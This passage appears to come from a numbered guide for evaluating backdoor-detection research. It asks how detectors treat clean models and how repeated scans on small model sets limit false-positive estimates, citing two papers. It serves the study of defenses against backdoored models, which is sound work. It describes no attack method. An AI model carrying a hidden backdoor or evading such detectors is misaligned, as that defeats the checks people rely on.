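5. **How did clean models fare?** Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed do not discuss this. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) does. Its method left three quarters of clean models alone, and its unnecessary repairs to the rest cost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy.
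6. **How much did results vary over repeated runs, and what did the builders repeat?** *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* used ten clean and ten backdoored models per dataset and scanned each five times. Repeated scans measure the detector's own randomness, but they don't add clean models, and even a perfect record on ten clean models allows an FPR of up to 26%.
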